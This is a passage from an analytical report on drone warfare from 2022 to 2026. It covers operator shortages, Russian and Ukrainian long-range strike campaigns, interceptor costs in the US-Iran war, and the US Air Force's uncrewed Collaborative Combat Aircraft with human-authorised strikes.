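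Reconnaissance offers similar savings. With Sine Engineering's software, a small quadcopter flies itself to an observation point, stays for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the operator only turns the camera. Chulyk said 70% to 80% of the current need for autonomy was in reconnaissance. Better reconnaissance also makes strike crews more productive, because they have no reason to launch until someone finds a target.

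FPVs gain much less. The Lasar's Group trainer compared an FPV flight to a ten-minute ride on a quad bike, and the flight needs the operator's attention almost throughout. To run several FPVs at once, an operator would need software that can find targets as well as follow a route.

### How far autonomy had relieved the shortage

In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, found that both sides' systems still relied mainly on operators, despite claims about swarms and full autonomy. A year later, some units had software that did more of the flying for bomber and reconnaissance drones. But most FPVs, which do much of the killing, still seem to need an operator each.

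Demand for operators had not fallen either. Brovdi wanted to double his branch's share of the army, and Russia was trying to add 78,000 people to its drone forces in a year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expected scarce talent to remain a key constraint for Russia. Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the US Army, which was not fighting in this war, was also short of trained operators.

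By late 2026 autonomy had probably eased the shortage of operators without ending it. Cable and terminal guidance had made average operators more useful, and a few units had increased the number of drones each operator could handle for particular tasks. Autonomy had done less to reduce the number of people needed near the front.

A Rubicon quadcopter crew has three or four people, and if software replaces the pilot, people are still needed to carry batteries and fit warheads. A raid by five bombers takes 15 people if each bomber needs a pilot and two people to prepare it, and 11 if one pilot controls all five. Yevhen Lesin of Nemesis, a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned that some automation adds work. He said that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems that take more people to solve.

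## Long-range strikes without crews, 2022 to 2026: what limited them instead

FPV crews work within reach of enemy drones, but the people who launch a long-range one-way attack drone can be hundreds of kilometres from its target. They load a route, launch the drone and prepare the next one. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have launched huge numbers of these drones at each other's cities, factories and air bases, and in 2026 Iran used them against the United States and its allies. These campaigns are the closest thing so far to a test of air war without pilots at risk.

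### Russia's drones, from propellers to jets

Russia began its systematic strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure in the autumn of 2022. Its main drone was the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia later built itself as the Geran-2. It is propeller-driven and flies at 150 to 180 kilometres an hour. The German foundation KAS counted 13,300 Russian air attacks in 2024 and 56,700 in 2025. Long-range drones made up almost all of the 2025 attacks, but many of them were decoys. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counted 5,131 launches in December 2025 and classed 3,065 as strike drones.

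Ukraine stopped 98% of the drones in February 2025 but only 80% that October, so the share getting through rose tenfold. Ukraine raised its interception rate again over the winter by using interceptor drones, small electric aircraft that ram their targets or explode beside them. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes how radar, cameras and microphones tracked each Geran, and how software steered the interceptor for the last part of its flight. The operator only had to launch it in the right direction, so Ukraine could expand this defence without needing many expert pilots. By February 2026 interceptor drones made about a third of all interceptions, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV*.

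The monthly figures for 2026 show the improvement and then its reversal. The spring and early summer figures come from KAS, and the November figure comes from Owl Insight (2026), *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, a newsletter that compiles both governments' reports.

| 2026 | Russian drones that got through | Objects hit |
|---|---|---|
| March | 671 | 515 |
| April | 722 | 595 |
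| May | 634 | 458 |
| June | 571 | 485 |
| November | 1,137 | no figure |

Ukraine stopped 89% of the estimated 6,600 drones launched in April. Roughly one drone in eleven hit something. The hit rate was higher for strike drones alone, because the total includes decoys.

Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. The first model, the Geran-3, flies at 300 to 350 kilometres an hour, and the later Geran-4 and Geran-5 are faster. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. In September it launched 2,730, and Ukraine stopped only 55% of them, according to figures from President Zelensky reported by Fenbert (2026) in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*.

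Doubling a drone's speed halves the time the defenders have to react. A Geran-2 detected 60 kilometres from its target takes about 22 minutes to arrive, and a Geran-3 takes about 11. The interceptor also has to fly faster, and Vernon notes that the power an aircraft needs rises with the cube of its speed. An interceptor flying twice as fast therefore needs about eight times the power, which is hard for a small battery to supply.

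Ukraine adapted again within months. In November it stopped 73% of the 2,809 jet drones Russia launched and 89% of the other drones. Jets made up 44% of launches but two-thirds of the drones that got through. In the last full week of the month, 255 jets and about 70 other drones got through (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces were stopping at least 80% of the jets.

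The drones that get through still do serious harm. Russian strikes killed 534 civilians in October 2026, according to *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news aggregator h.ua. The United Nations found that civilian deaths that month were 95% higher than a year earlier. The toll includes people killed by missiles, bombs and other weapons, so it doesn't show how many the drones killed.

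### Factories, engines and Chinese parts

Between July 2025 and November 2026, Russia replaced nearly half of its drones with a better type but barely increased the number it launched. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* gives an average of 203 drones a day for July 2025, or about 6,300 for the month. In November 2026, Russia launched 6,421.

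A limited supply of drones is the most likely explanation for this, at least for the jets. A shortage of pilots cannot explain it. *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, puts output of the two newest models at 3,000 a month, close to the number of jets Russia launched in September and November. *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026) reported a mid-November warning from Ukraine's prime minister of up to 6,500 jet launches that month, but the actual number was less than half of that. Russia could still launch more for a short time by saving up drones, and it launched 40% of November's jets in a single week.

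Russia can expand its drone factories more easily than its supply of parts. Factory space was probably not the limit, since Harasym and colleagues describe new assembly buildings going up all year at Alabuga, Russia's main drone factory. The Geran-3 drone uses a small Chinese jet engine, the Telefly JT80, and early in 2026 a Chinese state-owned company supplied 46 tonnes of raw material for making carbon fibre. KAS calls China the most important supporter of Russian drone production.

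Ukraine also attacks the supply chain directly. Russian launches fell to 75 a day in early August 2025, the start of a decline that KAS attributes to Ukrainian strikes on factories and suppliers. The Institute for Science and International Security listed such strikes as only one possible cause, alongside component shortages and preparations for a larger attack. Some experts thought the reason was political, since Putin was about to meet President Trump in Alaska.

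Ukraine and the United States also depend on China. Ukraine buys most of its fibre-optic cable there. According to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, the United States cannot mass-produce autonomous drones until there are alternatives to Chinese components. A country at war can train its own pilots, though slowly, but it cannot quickly replace engines it can no longer import.

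### Ukraine's strikes on refineries and air bases

Ukraine began its long-range campaign with a few aircraft. In December 2022 it sent converted Soviet jet drones against two bomber bases deep inside Russia. From early 2024 it concentrated on oil refineries, using propeller drones that it built in growing numbers.

*В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, tallies defence ministry reports of Ukrainian drones shot down. The ministry says it shot down an average of 118 a day at the start of 2026 and 537 a day by November. Its total for the year passed 122,000, about three times the number of aircraft Germany built in 1944, though the German aircraft were far larger. No air force could have found crews for 122,000 flights they were not meant to survive.

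Russia reports only the drones it claims to have destroyed, and Ukraine does not publish its launches, so outsiders cannot calculate what share got through. Owl Insight considers the Russian data heavily manipulated and points to videos of burning targets on nights when the ministry reported only successes. Russia's count may also include small drones shot down near the border.

The damage strikes do is a better guide to their effect. Nearly half of the Ukrainian deep strikes that Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) recorded that month were on oil and gas sites, and they affected about 60% of Russia's refining capacity. That figure probably counts the full capacity of every refinery hit, even if a strike stopped only one unit. Small warheads also make lasting damage difficult. A drone can burn a distillation column, but the owners can often repair or bypass it, so Ukraine has to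 strike again, as Allied bombers did at the Leuna oil plant.

Air bases differ from other targets because the aircraft on them may be impossible to replace. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near several Russian bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials thought the number was nearer 20, with about ten destroyed. Many were long-range bombers of types that Russia no longer builds. In November 2025 an attack on an aircraft plant at Taganrog destroyed two one-of-a-kind test aircraft, according to Barič's *Air War over Ukraine*. Ukraine risked no pilots in either attack, and Russia lost few if any pilots along with the aircraft.

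### What crewed aircraft still did

Russian pilots flew low over Ukraine in the first weeks of the invasion, often with unguided bombs, and air defences shot many of them down. The pilots soon stopped flying far beyond the front. From 2023 they increasingly relied on glide bombs, ordinary bombs fitted with wings and satellite guidance, which Vernon counts among the most effective weapons of the war. These bombs glide for tens of kilometres, so pilots can protect themselves by releasing them from behind their own lines, much as NATO crews over Kosovo protected themselves by flying high.

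Using long-range strikes without crews seems to have kept Russia's aircraft losses low. By the end of 2025, open-source researchers had confirmed the loss of well over 100 Russian fixed-wing aircraft, including those destroyed on the ground. That is two or three a month, a small loss for a force that flies daily. The number of aircrew lost is much less certain because Russia does not publish it.

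In the week of 22 to 28 November 2026 Russia used more than 1,600 aerial bombs, 1,960 drones and eight missiles. If each bomb weighed 250 kilograms, towards the lower end of the usual range, the bombs totalled about 400 tonnes. About 325 drones got through. A Shahed's warhead usually weighs 50 to 90 kilograms, so even if none had been decoys, they delivered between 16 and 29 tonnes. Crewed aircraft therefore still dropped most of the weight, but their glide bombs could not reach a power station 500 kilometres behind the front, as drones could.

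Russia could attack with missiles and drones without endangering its crews, but Ukraine still risked pilots to defend against them. The first Ukrainian class to train on the American F-16 in Arizona took from October 2023 to May 2024, even though its members could already fly Soviet-built fighters. By the end of June 2025, Ukraine had lost four F-16s and three of their pilots, at least two of whom died while defending against missiles and drones.

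Fighters became more important as the jet drones outran the cheap interceptors. In November 2025 Ukraine's air force flew 368 sorties and destroyed about 400 targets, according to Online.ua's *November 2025. Ukrainian air defense destroyed over 9,700 Russian drones and missiles*. A year later Drapatyi said F-16s accounted for 40% of the jet drones Ukraine shot down. If that share held throughout November 2026, F-16s shot down about 825 jet drones that month. He described a shortage of air-to-air missiles, not pilots, for both the F-16s and Ukraine's older MiGs.

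### The war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 set a very strong crewed air force against an opponent that relied on missiles and drones. American and Israeli aircraft opened it with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. The most intense fighting lasted 39 days. A 60-day ceasefire signed on 17 June held for little more than a week (Al Bawaba, *US-Iran ceasefire expires today*, 2026). After an attack on a merchant ship, the United States bombed targets on the Iranian coast. *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (D'Urso, 2026) reported a second halt by the end of the month. That halt did not last either, and in early December the two sides were still exchanging occasional strikes while the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

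In the first 39 days of the war with Iran, US forces fired 13,629 strike munitions at more than 13,000 targets, about 350 a day, according to CSIS. Russian drones hit 485 objects in the whole of June 2026, or 16 a day. The two counts use different definitions, but that cannot explain a more than twentyfold difference. US forces suppressed Iran's air defences within days, so their aircraft could then fly close enough to drop guided bombs costing about $100,000 each instead of firing Tomahawks at $2.6 million. Russia never suppressed Ukraine's air defences, so it had to keep sending drones through them.

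Finding targets had once been slow too. Steckler cites an official's account of Maven, an American targeting system. Image-recognition software raised the number of targets Maven could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000, about fourteen times the number US forces struck. Target processing no longer limited the bombing, but Steckler adds that the faster pace did not bring strategic success.

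American crews survived well, and more than half of the aircraft lost or damaged by October were Reapers. CSIS thinks this is because commanders are more willing to risk uncrewed aircraft. By November the whole war had killed 23 Americans, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026). Iran's losses were far heavier, with about 1,700 civilians reported killed by mid-year.

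Iran's campaign hardly depended on pilots. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition* counts 2,308 ballistic and 59 cruise missiles fired in the first 120 days, and Iran also launched drones. The attacks fell by 80% to 90% after about the first five days, probably both because Iran was rationing what it had left and because the bombing had destroyed its launchers. Defenders stopped up to 90% of the incoming weapons, but those that got through damaged at least 228 structures on US bases, according to a *Washington Post* count that CSIS cites. They also damaged aircraft, including an E-3 radar plane on an unprotected taxiway. Even so, CSIS found little evidence that these attacks had materially restricted US operations.

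The United States also used one-way drones called LUCAS, a copy of the Shahed, but CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* notes that few were available. The Pentagon has not said how many it fired. Popular Information thinks they served mainly to saturate Iranian defences.

### Running out of interceptors

The scarcest American weapons were defensive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) studied the first 96 hours of the war and found that it was using up interceptors and long-range missiles fastest, which also take the longest to replace.

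A defender that can detect attacks well needs fewer interceptors. CSIS assumes that US crews used shoot-look-shoot, firing one interceptor and then a second only if the first missed. If, for illustration, each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, this stops 91% of attackers and uses an average of 1.3 interceptors on each. Firing two at once stops the same share but uses two on each. Crews with too little warning have to fire at least two at once. Iran had damaged at least a dozen radars and satellite terminals. Using 10 or 11 interceptors on one missile, or eight Patriots on one drone, could not continue, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, the London research institute.

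The commentary also predicted that within about a month the United States would run out of THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. That did not happen, partly because Iran fired far less after the first week. But in July Army Times (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that only 234 to 278 were left. The United States had also used about 65% of its Patriot interceptors and had fewer than 1,000 left.

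Factories could not replace the missiles in time. The army had received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023 and expected none until April 2027. According to Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), the SM-3, a naval interceptor, costs $28.7 million and takes about five and a half years to deliver, far longer than it takes to train a drone pilot. Stocks of THAAD, Patriot and Tomahawk missiles will take three years or more to recover, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. SM-3 stocks should take only about two years, probably because earlier orders are already in production.

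CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* concludes that the country still has enough missiles for any plausible fighting with Iran. The shortage may have hurt Ukraine first. Ukraine stopped 37% of Russian ballistic missiles in the first quarter of 2026 but only 17% in April. KAS suggests that one reason was the Iran war's demand for American interceptors, since those fired over the Gulf were no longer available to Ukraine.

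### What it costs to stop a drone

Commentators often compare a cheap drone with the expensive missile that destroys it. The comparison depends entirely on which weapon the defender uses.

Russia's larger raids are roughly 60% Shaheds and 40% Gerbera decoys. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the price of a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000 and of a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000. At the midpoints of those ranges, an attack by 100 drones in that mix costs $3.7 million. The defenders cannot reliably tell the two types apart, so they shoot at all of them. The next table uses prices from Vernon and assumes that each target takes either two interceptor drones or one rocket or missile.

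| Weapon | Price per shot | Cost of engaging 100 drones | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | $0.6 million | $0.16 |
| Guided rocket | $40,000 | $4 million | $1.08 |
| Air-to-air missile | $400,000 | $40 million | $10.81 |

The defender spends far less than the attacker when it uses interceptor drones, and far more when it uses air-to-air missiles. Jet drones therefore matter even when Ukraine shoots most of them down, because they threaten the cheap layer that keeps air defence affordable, as Vivdych (2026) argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*. They also cost Russia more, at an estimated several times the price of a Geran-2. If a jet drone costs $180,000, the missile used against it costs a little more than twice as much, compared with nearly seven times as much as a Geran-2.

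Who gains when a defender fires a missile at a drone depends on the damage prevented as well as the prices of the two weapons. Suppose a strike drone that gets through does an average of $1 million of damage, an invented figure. If 60% of the drones are armed and a missile stops its target nine times in ten, each missile prevents an average of $540,000 of damage. A $400,000 missile is then worth firing, although it costs several times as much as a Shahed. The same missile would be wasted on a drone heading for an empty field.

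Money may not buy more missiles either. Gulf states had the funds to defend themselves, but CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reported that their interceptor stocks were running low and that quick resupply could come only from American stocks. Those states saved their best interceptors by using helicopters, fighters and short-range weapons against drones. A Ukrainian commander with ten air-to-air missiles and no delivery date for more has to consider what else may come that night, because if he fires them all at drones, whatever the drones cost, the next cruise missile may get through.

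## Autonomous combat aircraft beside crewed fighters, 2016 to 2026

Ukraine's F-16s could catch the jet drones that outran its cheap interceptors, but each F-16 needed a pilot with years of training. The United States has far more fighter pilots than Ukraine, but its air force still has too few to fill its posts. The air force is now buying uncrewed jets that carry the same missiles as its fighters and fly beside them.

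### The fighter-pilot shortage

In September 2026 the US Air Force was 2,407 pilots short. Clark Quinn, the general in charge of training, expected it to take 15 to 20 years to close the gap, according to Ryan (2026) in *Air Force*. At that pace, the shortage would shrink by an average of only 120 to 160 pilots a year.

Fighter pilots make up much of the shortage. *Want Combat Airpower?* (Penney, 2025) counts 1,142 fighter posts among nearly 1,850 vacancies in 2024. The study comes from the Mitchell Institute, which is affiliated with an association that lobbies for the Air Force. Simple Flying's *Why The US Air Force Is Short 1,000 Fighter Pilots* (2026) put the fighter gap at about 1,000 in July 2026, despite a $50,000 bonus for pilots who stay. John Venable, also of the Mitchell Institute, thinks the total could be far higher. He told The Jerusalem Post that, anecdotally, 4,000 posts were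 empty (*Many pilots in US Air Force below minimum sortie requirement for combat*).

In 2024 James Slife, then the Air Force's second-ranking general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service had trained about 200 too few pilots a year for ten years. In 2026 it expected to train 1,500, a number it last reached in 1991. Everstine notes in *Debrief* that it had two more training bases then. The Air Force increased training partly by sending recruits to civilian flying schools, so they now begin military training with about 120 flying hours instead of 30.

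A new fighter pilot then learns on a propeller trainer and moves on to the T-38C, a jet trainer that AETC, the Air Force's training command, describes as 60 years old. Basic qualification costs $5.6 million for an F-16 pilot and $10.9 million for an F-22 pilot, according to RAND Corporation figures reported by Proto Thema (2019). Air Force officials told GAO that it takes about five years to develop a pilot who can lead combat missions. Even at the F-22 price, 1,000 new pilots would cost about $11 billion, which the United States can afford, but spending more wouldn't shorten the five years.

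Most front-line squadrons have the pilots they need. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *2024 Air, Space & Cyber—Pilot Shortage* (2024), a general explained that this is because the Air Force fills operational, training and test units first and leaves other posts empty. Many of those posts are staff jobs for experienced pilots. An F-35 pilot at a base that had been waiting for delayed aircraft asked "what pilot shortage?", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders*.

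Usable fighters are scarce too. Aero Corner's *The US Air Force Fighter Fleet Has Dropped* cites a congressional report that counts 1,098 fighters in combat units, with an average age of about 27 years. In 2024 only 53.9% of fighters were ready to fly on a given day, down from 72.9% in 1995. At the 2024 rate, about 590 of the 1,098 could fly.

In *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum* (Stassis, 2026), a Mitchell Institute expert says fighter pilots were flying about one sortie a month and needed about nine to count as combat-ready. One a month seems too low for the whole force, because it is perhaps 20 hours a year, and fighter pilots flew 200 to 300 hours in 2015. If the figure is even roughly right for some squadrons, their pilots are waiting for aircraft.

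Penney argues that the shrinking fleet caused the pilot shortage. New pilots gain experience by flying with veterans, so a squadron with few working jets can take in few new pilots, no matter how many the schools train. So in peacetime, the number of aircraft probably limits American fighter sorties more than the number of pilots does. Penney worries more about a long war with China, in which the Air Force would lose experienced pilots and have no reserve to replace them.

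### Simulated dogfights

Software was beating fighter pilots in simulators by 2016. That year a program called ALPHA, developed by a small company with the University of Cincinnati, repeatedly shot down Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel who had taught air combat. ALPHA followed a large set of rules, which its developers had improved by keeping the rule sets that fought best and combining them into new ones.

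A public contest four years later got much more attention. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to build programs that could fight in a simulated F-16. Several used reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a program over a huge number of practice fights to favour actions that earned higher scores. In August 2020 the program from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat the other teams' programs and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

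The contest left out most of what makes air combat hard. The programs were given the opponent's exact position, while a real pilot has to work it out from radar, radio and his own eyes. The aircraft could use only guns, although modern fighters mostly kill with missiles from a distance. Heron's program also won by firing as the two aircraft flew head-on at each other, which peacetime rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The human pilot had trained under those rules for years. The result did show that software with perfect information about the situation could aim and manoeuvre better than a very good pilot.

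### The X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force then moved the programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In December 2022 several programs flew it for a total of more than 17 hours. In September 2023 one of them fought a crewed F-16 over California, and the two jets passed within about 2,000 feet of each other.

Software flew the X-62A in these fights. Two safety pilots were aboard to switch the software off if necessary, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code between flights over the course of 21 flights. Changing code corrects flying errors much faster than retraining a squadron, but the number of changes also shows how much the simulators had got wrong or left out.

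Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while software flew it against another F-16. By then the main doubt had shifted from whether software could fly a fighter well to whether it could judge a confused situation.

### Live tests in Europe, Turkey, Australia and China

Most modern air combat happens beyond visual range, where pilots fire at aircraft they see only on radar. In early summer 2025, the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, a Helsing program, for this kind of combat in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur flew three times, the last time against a real crewed Gripen. It steered the aircraft through the engagement and signaled when the pilot should fire. The pilot could take back control at any time, and no one fired a real missile.

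In November 2025 the Turkish company Baykar tested the Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet, against a jet-powered target drone over the Black Sea. The Kızılelma found the target with its own radar and destroyed it with a Turkish air-to-air missile. Operators on the ground oversaw the mission, and F-16s flew alongside. Baykar described the aircraft as autonomous, but the test required less tactical judgement than the Gripen tests because the target did not fight back.

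About a week later, Australia published details of a trial with a clearer division of work. Boeing's Australian-built MQ-28 Ghost Bat flew with a crewed F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, an airliner-sized radar aircraft. The fighter's sensors found a target drone, and the three aircraft shared its position. Software then moved the MQ-28 into a firing position. An operator aboard the E-7A was responsible for the MQ-28 during the flight, so no fighter pilot had to direct it. The operator authorised the shot, and the missile destroyed the target. In an earlier trial, one operator in an E-7A had handled two real MQ-28s and one simulated one.

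Chinese researchers reported in 2023 that a small drone flown by software had beaten another, flown by a person on the ground, within about 90 seconds. The comparison favoured the software, because the person lacked the physical sensations and wide view of a pilot in a cockpit. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released film of its GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed jet, flying with a J-20 fighter. Formation flight is a modest task, and the film could not show how much of the flying the GJ-11's software was doing or who was giving it orders. China has a two-seat version of the J-20, whose second crew member could direct drones while the first flies.

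### The American programme

The largest published plan is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme to buy uncrewed jets that fly missions alongside crewed fighters. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave production contracts to General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, and to Anduril, which was founded in 2017. General Atomics makes the FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril makes the FQ-44 Fury. "F" stands for fighter and "Q" for uncrewed, according to GovCon Wire, and the prototypes have a "Y" in front.

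The U.S. Air Force plans to buy more than 150 of these jets by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Novelly (2026) reports in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* that the first contracts cover three production batches.

The Air Force's announcement does not include a price per jet. Kendall had aimed for a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $20 million to $30 million. For 2027, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs and another $150 million for advance purchases, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). At $25 million each, the $996.5 million would buy about 40 jets, or fewer if it also has to cover spares and support equipment.

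The FQ-42 carries missiles inside its body, which makes it harder for radar to detect, while the FQ-44 carries them under its wings. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) suggests that commanders could use one type as a missile carrier and the other as a stealthy scout. It also reports that Anduril builds the FQ-44 with more than 90% commercially available components and has laid out a factory in Ohio for mass production. Trevithick's *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (2026) reports that General Atomics has brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it meet rising demand over the next six years.

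The Air Force is buying the jets separately from the software that flies them, and reports differ on how many companies are involved. Novelly's article refers to "six other companies", while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* refers to "three other firms". The U.S. Air Force announcement lists a pool of six, made up of the two aircraft builders, Anduril and General Atomics, and four others: Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money to start producing software immediately.

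Those three are competing in the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy software from any of the six for six years, and it will pay the full licence fee only if the product proves useful to its operators.

Increment 2, the second group of CCAs, is at an earlier stage. Up to six designs could go forward, and the concept phase may end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). The Air Force passed over Northrop Grumman's aircraft for the first contracts, but the company had flown its Talon Blue by early October 2026 and hopes to win a later order (Rogoway, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown*).

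### Missile shots and the first large exercise

Before the first missile shot, the YFQ-44A carried dummy missiles so that engineers could measure how it handled, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Testers then checked the link between the aircraft and the weapon in simulated conditions to make sure that the jet did exactly what the operator commanded.

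The Anduril jet fired a real missile in July 2026, and the General Atomics jet did so in November. Air Data News reports that in the July test, a human operator authorised the shot and the aircraft then carried out the whole firing sequence. Both jets fired at simulated targets. The tests showed that they could release a missile on command, but the Turkish and Australian drones had already destroyed real flying targets.

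In another 2026 exercise, a unit of ordinary operators prepared and controlled every YFQ-44A sortie without engineers or test pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that the unit also worked out how to deploy and maintain the jets. Operating without these specialists affects the number of sorties as much as flying skill does, because a jet that needs its designers on site could not operate from many bases at once.

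December's Emerald Flag exercise in Florida is the first large exercise for both the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, and it includes older and newer crewed fighters (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF*). Four of these Collaborative Combat Aircraft are taking part (Aviation Week, *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*). Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, describes the exercise as a new kind of opportunity to see how they work with crewed aircraft. The Air Force has said it will release only limited details afterwards.

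### How a pilot directs an uncrewed jet

A fighter pilot gives a CCA a task instead of flying it directly, and its software works out how to do it. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In another test in February 2026, the pilot ordered the drone over a data link to patrol an area and engage simulated threats, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*.

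In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one of the actual CCAs, a YFQ-44A. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) compares the pilot to a quarterback calling the play for an American football team.

A typical attack would begin with the pilot marking an area for the CCA to search. The software then plans a route and flies it. If the CCA or another aircraft detects something, the software proposes a target. The pilot decides whether it is hostile and approves the attack, and the software manoeuvres the CCA into range and fires. Only the decision to attack needs the pilot's full attention, so in principle one pilot can direct several jets.

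It is still uncertain how many drones one fighter pilot can control. In 2023 Kendall arrived at a figure of 1,000 CCAs by assuming two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, has said that one pilot could control up to eight. The three F-22 tests each paired one fighter with one drone, so they don't show whether a pilot can control more.

The average workload is a poor guide to how many CCAs one pilot can direct. Suppose each CCA needs a ten-second decision every two minutes. Eight would take up two-thirds of the pilot's time, which is probably too much for someone also flying a fighter. Four would take up a third, but an enemy formation may appear to all four at once, and the pilot would then make the last decision 40 seconds after it appeared. At a closing speed of half a kilometre a second, the enemy would by then be 20 kilometres nearer.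 Software that sorts the targets and lets the pilot make one decision for the whole group would raise the limit.

### What a factory can sustain

To apply the replacement model to uncrewed jets, suppose, as an illustration, that factories deliver 20 a month and the enemy destroys 10% of the fleet each month. The fleet settles at 20 ÷ 0.10, or 200 jets, whatever its size at the start:

| Jets at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
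|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 172 | 192 | 198 | 200 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 500 | 285 | 224 | 207 | 200 |

A larger starting fleet can fight harder for the first year or two, which may be enough to win.

Planned American output is much lower than 20 a month. If the first 150 CCAs arrive evenly from 2027 to 2029, factories will deliver about 4.2 a month. At a monthly loss of 10%, that would sustain only 42 jets, and a fleet of 150 would fall to about 72 within a year. To keep all 150, the Air Force would have to hold losses to 2.8% a month. If each jet flies ten sorties a month, that is just under 0.3% per sortie. The United States lost aircraft at almost exactly that rate over Iran, where its forces had suppressed the air defences within days.

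Production may rise a great deal. If the other 850 of the planned 1,000 jets arrived between 2030 and 2032, an illustrative assumption, output would be about 24 a month. That would sustain a fleet of 240 jets at a 10% monthly loss. At those rates, a fleet that began the war at 1,000 would take about ten months to fall to 500, which would give the factories some time to expand.

CCAs could greatly reduce pilot losses even if the factories struggle. In a hypothetical example, an air force with 200 crewed single-seat fighters loses 10% of them a month and recovers none of the pilots, so it loses 20 pilots in the first month. If CCAs take over the dangerous work and 100 crewed fighters direct them from farther back, losing 2% a month, the air force loses two pilots and 20 CCAs. It can replace two pilots a month much more easily than 20. But this works only if the crewed fighters can stay farther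 back, and an enemy who understands the arrangement will try to shoot those fighters down first.

### The limits that remain

Anduril's jet uses an engine made for business jets, so the factory that makes it already has experience and other customers. That helps at first, but a wartime order would compete with civilian orders and depend on how fast one specialised supplier could grow. The supply of small jet engines limited Russia's production of long-range drones in much the same way.

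Missiles could run short sooner. Each CCA in the first group is expected to carry two AIM-120s, the missile both types fired in 2026. In the mid-2020s, American industry was making about 1,200 a year for the United States and its allies, and planned to make more. If 200 CCAs flew ten sorties a month each and fired both missiles on a quarter of them, they would use 1,000 missiles a month, or about ten months' production at the mid-2020s rate. The United States has a large stock, but crewed fighters would use the same missiles. Once the stock was low, extra CCAs could still scout or act as decoys, but they would add little firepower.

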